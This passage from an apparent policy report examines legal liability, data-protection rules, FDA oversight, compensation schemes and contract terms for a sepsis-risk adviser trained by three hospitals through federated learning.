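
An injured patient could seek compensation under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Union's new law on defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The patient has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive also treats software as a product, which settles an old dispute.

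Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, which contains the original proposal, already includes this factor, and the final text adds the ability to acquire new features. A manufacturer can be liable if updates or learning under its control make a product defective after release, so a developer cannot avoid liability just by showing that the adviser was safe when released.

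The directive treats a product as new from the moment learning substantially changes it. An adviser that C installed in 2025 could therefore come under the new law in 2027 without C buying anything.

The patient at C has a fairly good case. The adviser systematically underestimated the risk for one kind of patient, and Holm and colleagues think product liability works best for systematic errors. They think it works poorly when the errors are scattered and no more frequent than those of similar systems, because a product can make some mistakes without being defective.

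The developer might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence the directive keeps from the older law. It could say that federated learning prevented it from seeing A's labels. The defence should fail in the example, since comparing three pairs of numbers would have revealed the problem.

Identifying the manufacturer may be harder. Under the directive, anyone who develops a product for their own use is a manufacturer, so if the hospitals built the adviser without a company, all three might qualify. Where several parties are liable, each can be liable for the whole amount. The patient could then recover everything from B, which did nothing wrong, and B would have to seek repayment from A.

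If a company built the adviser, it is less clear whether A is liable. The maker of a defective component can be liable, but the directive treats software, and not information, as a product. The weights that A sends to the coordinator have features of both, and courts have yet to decide such a case.

### When a score counts as a decision

European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that computers make alone and that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it much less certain that an advisory AI system avoids this rule because a person makes the final decision.

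The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Here, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The court worried that people would otherwise lack legal protection, because the agency would not count as making a decision and the bank could not explain how the agency had calculated the score.

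The ruling weakens the claim that someone who only makes a recommendation has not made a decision. It concerned credit, so applying it to hospitals is an inference. However, Holm and colleagues cite official guidance that decisions affecting access to health services can fall under the same rule.

Federated learning complicates matters because C can run the shared model on its own computers, without receiving a score from an outside agency. C then both produces the estimate and acts on it, so a court would have to ask whether the doctor was meaningfully involved. Showing that the doctor often agreed with the adviser would not settle this, but records of the doctor's judgements before seeing the advice would help.

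### Whether a clinician can review the basis of the advice

In the United States, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device in 2016. In January 2026 the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) updated the agency's interpretation of that exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists the four criteria that software must meet:

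- it does not analyse medical images or certain medical signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on those recommendations.

The sepsis adviser would almost certainly count as a device, for a reason unrelated to federated learning. The FDA's examples of device software include software whose recommendations need an immediate response, for instance within 24 hours.

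A federated adviser for less urgent decisions might avoid regulation as a medical device. Suppose twenty hospitals train a logistic regression that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack from age, smoking and blood tests. The FDA gives a similar risk score as an example of software it does not intend to regulate as a device. A doctor could read the weights, compare them with published research and see why one patient's estimate is 18%.

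The doctor could not inspect the records at the twenty hospitals, but doctors can't usually inspect the records behind a clinical trial either. They judge the trial from a description of its patients, methods and results. A federation could publish the same information, with separate results for each hospital. A large neural network would have more difficulty passing the FDA's test. The FDA also treats software as a device if it does not rely on well-understood and accepted sources, so a new shared model could count as a device until others have tested it.

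An adviser that passes the test does not need FDA review, on the assumption that a clinician can check each recommendation. Passing does not show that the adviser is safe. If the clinician is too busy to check its recommendations, the adviser may be in use without anyone having checked it.

Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer experiments with radiologists and other physicians support the concern much better.

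### Who should pay

If the doctor is liable, the patient knows whom to sue and the doctor has a reason to check the recommendation closely. But the doctor at C could not have found A's labelling error, and C, A and the developer would have less reason to prevent the next one. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that the doctor's liability may partly shield manufacturers and the hospitals that designed the workflow. The patient may also get nothing if the court decides that the doctor acted reasonably.

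Suing the AI system itself is no better. Holm and colleagues note that software has no money unless someone insures it, and that courts would have no sensible standard for judging whether it was negligent. Two systems that each identify 97% of patients with a cancer may miss different patients, so one system's success with a patient does not show that the other was negligent.

The hospitals could instead divide liability by contract. Suppose the patient wins €500,000 and the hospitals share the cost in proportion to the number of records each has. A pays €300,000, B pays €150,000 and C pays €50,000. This is simple, but B pays a large sum for an error it had no part in, and A pays only 60% of the cost of its own mistake. If the contract makes the hospital at fault pay everything, A has a stronger reason to check its labels, but secure aggregation makes it difficult to trace the error to A.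 A could also insist on favourable terms, because it would lose little by leaving the federation.

As a compromise, all the hospitals could pay into a fund according to size, with a surcharge for any that fails a regular check of its labels. This would give A a reason to be careful without requiring anyone to trace a particular injury. The patient would still have to prove a claim in court.

No-fault compensation removes most of that burden. Patients need to show only that care had an unexpected and harmful outcome. New Zealand introduced such a scheme in 1974. Patients there can't sue for damages, but claims staff gather the evidence and the scheme pays from levies and taxes. From 1992 patients had to show medical error, but the country dropped that requirement in 2005. Holm and colleagues report that the reforms increased both access to compensation and its cost.

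One proposal for handling AI errors is a fund that the state, developers and manufacturers could pay into. Claims staff would not need to know why the AI failed or whether another doctor would have followed its advice. The fund could also take over a patient's right to sue a developer and try to recover the money.

The most serious objection to a compensation fund is that hospitals and developers may become less careful if someone else pays for their mistakes. This matters more with a shared adviser, because one careless hospital can harm patients at the others. Letting the fund recover its payments from whoever was at fault would help. The fund would then have to trace the error, but it would have investigators and would see claims from all the hospitals, so it could notice that several older patients without a fever had suffered the same harm. A lawyer for one of those patients would probably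 never learn of the others.

No-fault schemes still have to decide what caused an injury. The woman at C had sepsis when she arrived, and some patients go into shock even after prompt treatment. The fund would have to decide whether her outcome was unexpected given how ill she already was.

For patients, a no-fault fund is the best of these options. The hospitals would still need a contract, because a fund that pays patients doesn't by itself make anyone check the labels.

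### What a federation agreement should settle

Article 25(4) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, component or process for it. The agreement must specify matters such as the information and technical access the provider needs. Under the July regulation, breaches of this duty can lead to fines.

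The article does not mention federations. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles the Act defines. Hospital A, for example, helps make the model and then uses it as a customer. A would be sensible to sign an agreement whether or not it legally counts as a supplier.

*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (2026), written by staff at Oregon Health & Science University and the chip company NVIDIA, gives academic medical centres a way to review federated learning projects. It identifies a lack of shared accountability between partners as a major gap. Under the framework, a governance committee and the hospital's head of information security give the data and the model separate ratings of high or low risk.

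If both are low risk, the project gets a quick review. If both are high risk, the committee checks for bias, poor performance at some sites, memorised patient data and vulnerability to attack. The hospitals vet the people who run the project, and must use differential privacy, homomorphic encryption or both. Homomorphic encryption lets a server combine updates without reading them, but in NVIDIA's tests it made training take 20% longer and messages 15 times larger. The framework also lists documents to keep, including evidence of each person's qualifications and a file showing what each role may do.

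The framework rates simple models as low risk and direct effects on patient care as high risk, so the sepsis adviser, a logistic regression that triggers alerts, fits both ratings. Encryption could hide A's faulty update from an investigator. The framework also suggests that the site with the most mature governance could lead a central review, but that site might well be A, which would then be reviewing its own mistake. The framework presents itself as an illustrative guide. It notes that federated learning creates shared legal responsibilities but does not say how to divide them.

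Software can enforce some of an agreement's terms. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier review of 89 federated methods for healthcare, 87 of which had no way to verify the identity of participating computers. Their platform, FLA³, blocks a hospital from taking part unless it can confirm the hospital's identity and current approval for the particular study. It also keeps signed records for auditors.

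They installed the platform at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, and tested its predictions separately in a simulated federation. The platform would stop a hospital whose ethics approval had expired, but it would not have stopped A, a genuine member with a valid approval and bad labels.

An agreement therefore has to cover the quality of the data as well as permission to take part. For the three hospitals, it might include these terms:

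| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Who takes on the legal duties of provider and manufacturer? | One named organisation, with insurance that covers all three hospitals |
| What counts as sepsis? | One written definition, with notice to the coordinator before any hospital changes its record software |
| Who compares the hospitals' data? | The coordinator, using counts for agreed groups of patients before each new version |
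| Who learns of a serious incident? | All three hospitals within 24 hours |
| Who may open stored updates? | An independent investigator, after a serious incident |
| Who pays? | A joint fund, with a surcharge for failed label checks |

The agreement should also specify how long the hospitals keep their records. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, but the product liability directive generally allows claims for ten years, and for up to 25 years when an injury is slow to appear. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could comply with the AI Act and still be unable to help a patient, or defend itself, several years later.

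The federation agreement needs a separate term for hospitals that leave. If A left next year, its labels would still affect the shared model, so the other hospitals should require A to keep its stored updates, help with investigations and contribute to claims until every version that learned from its records is out of use and the time limit for claims about those versions has passed.
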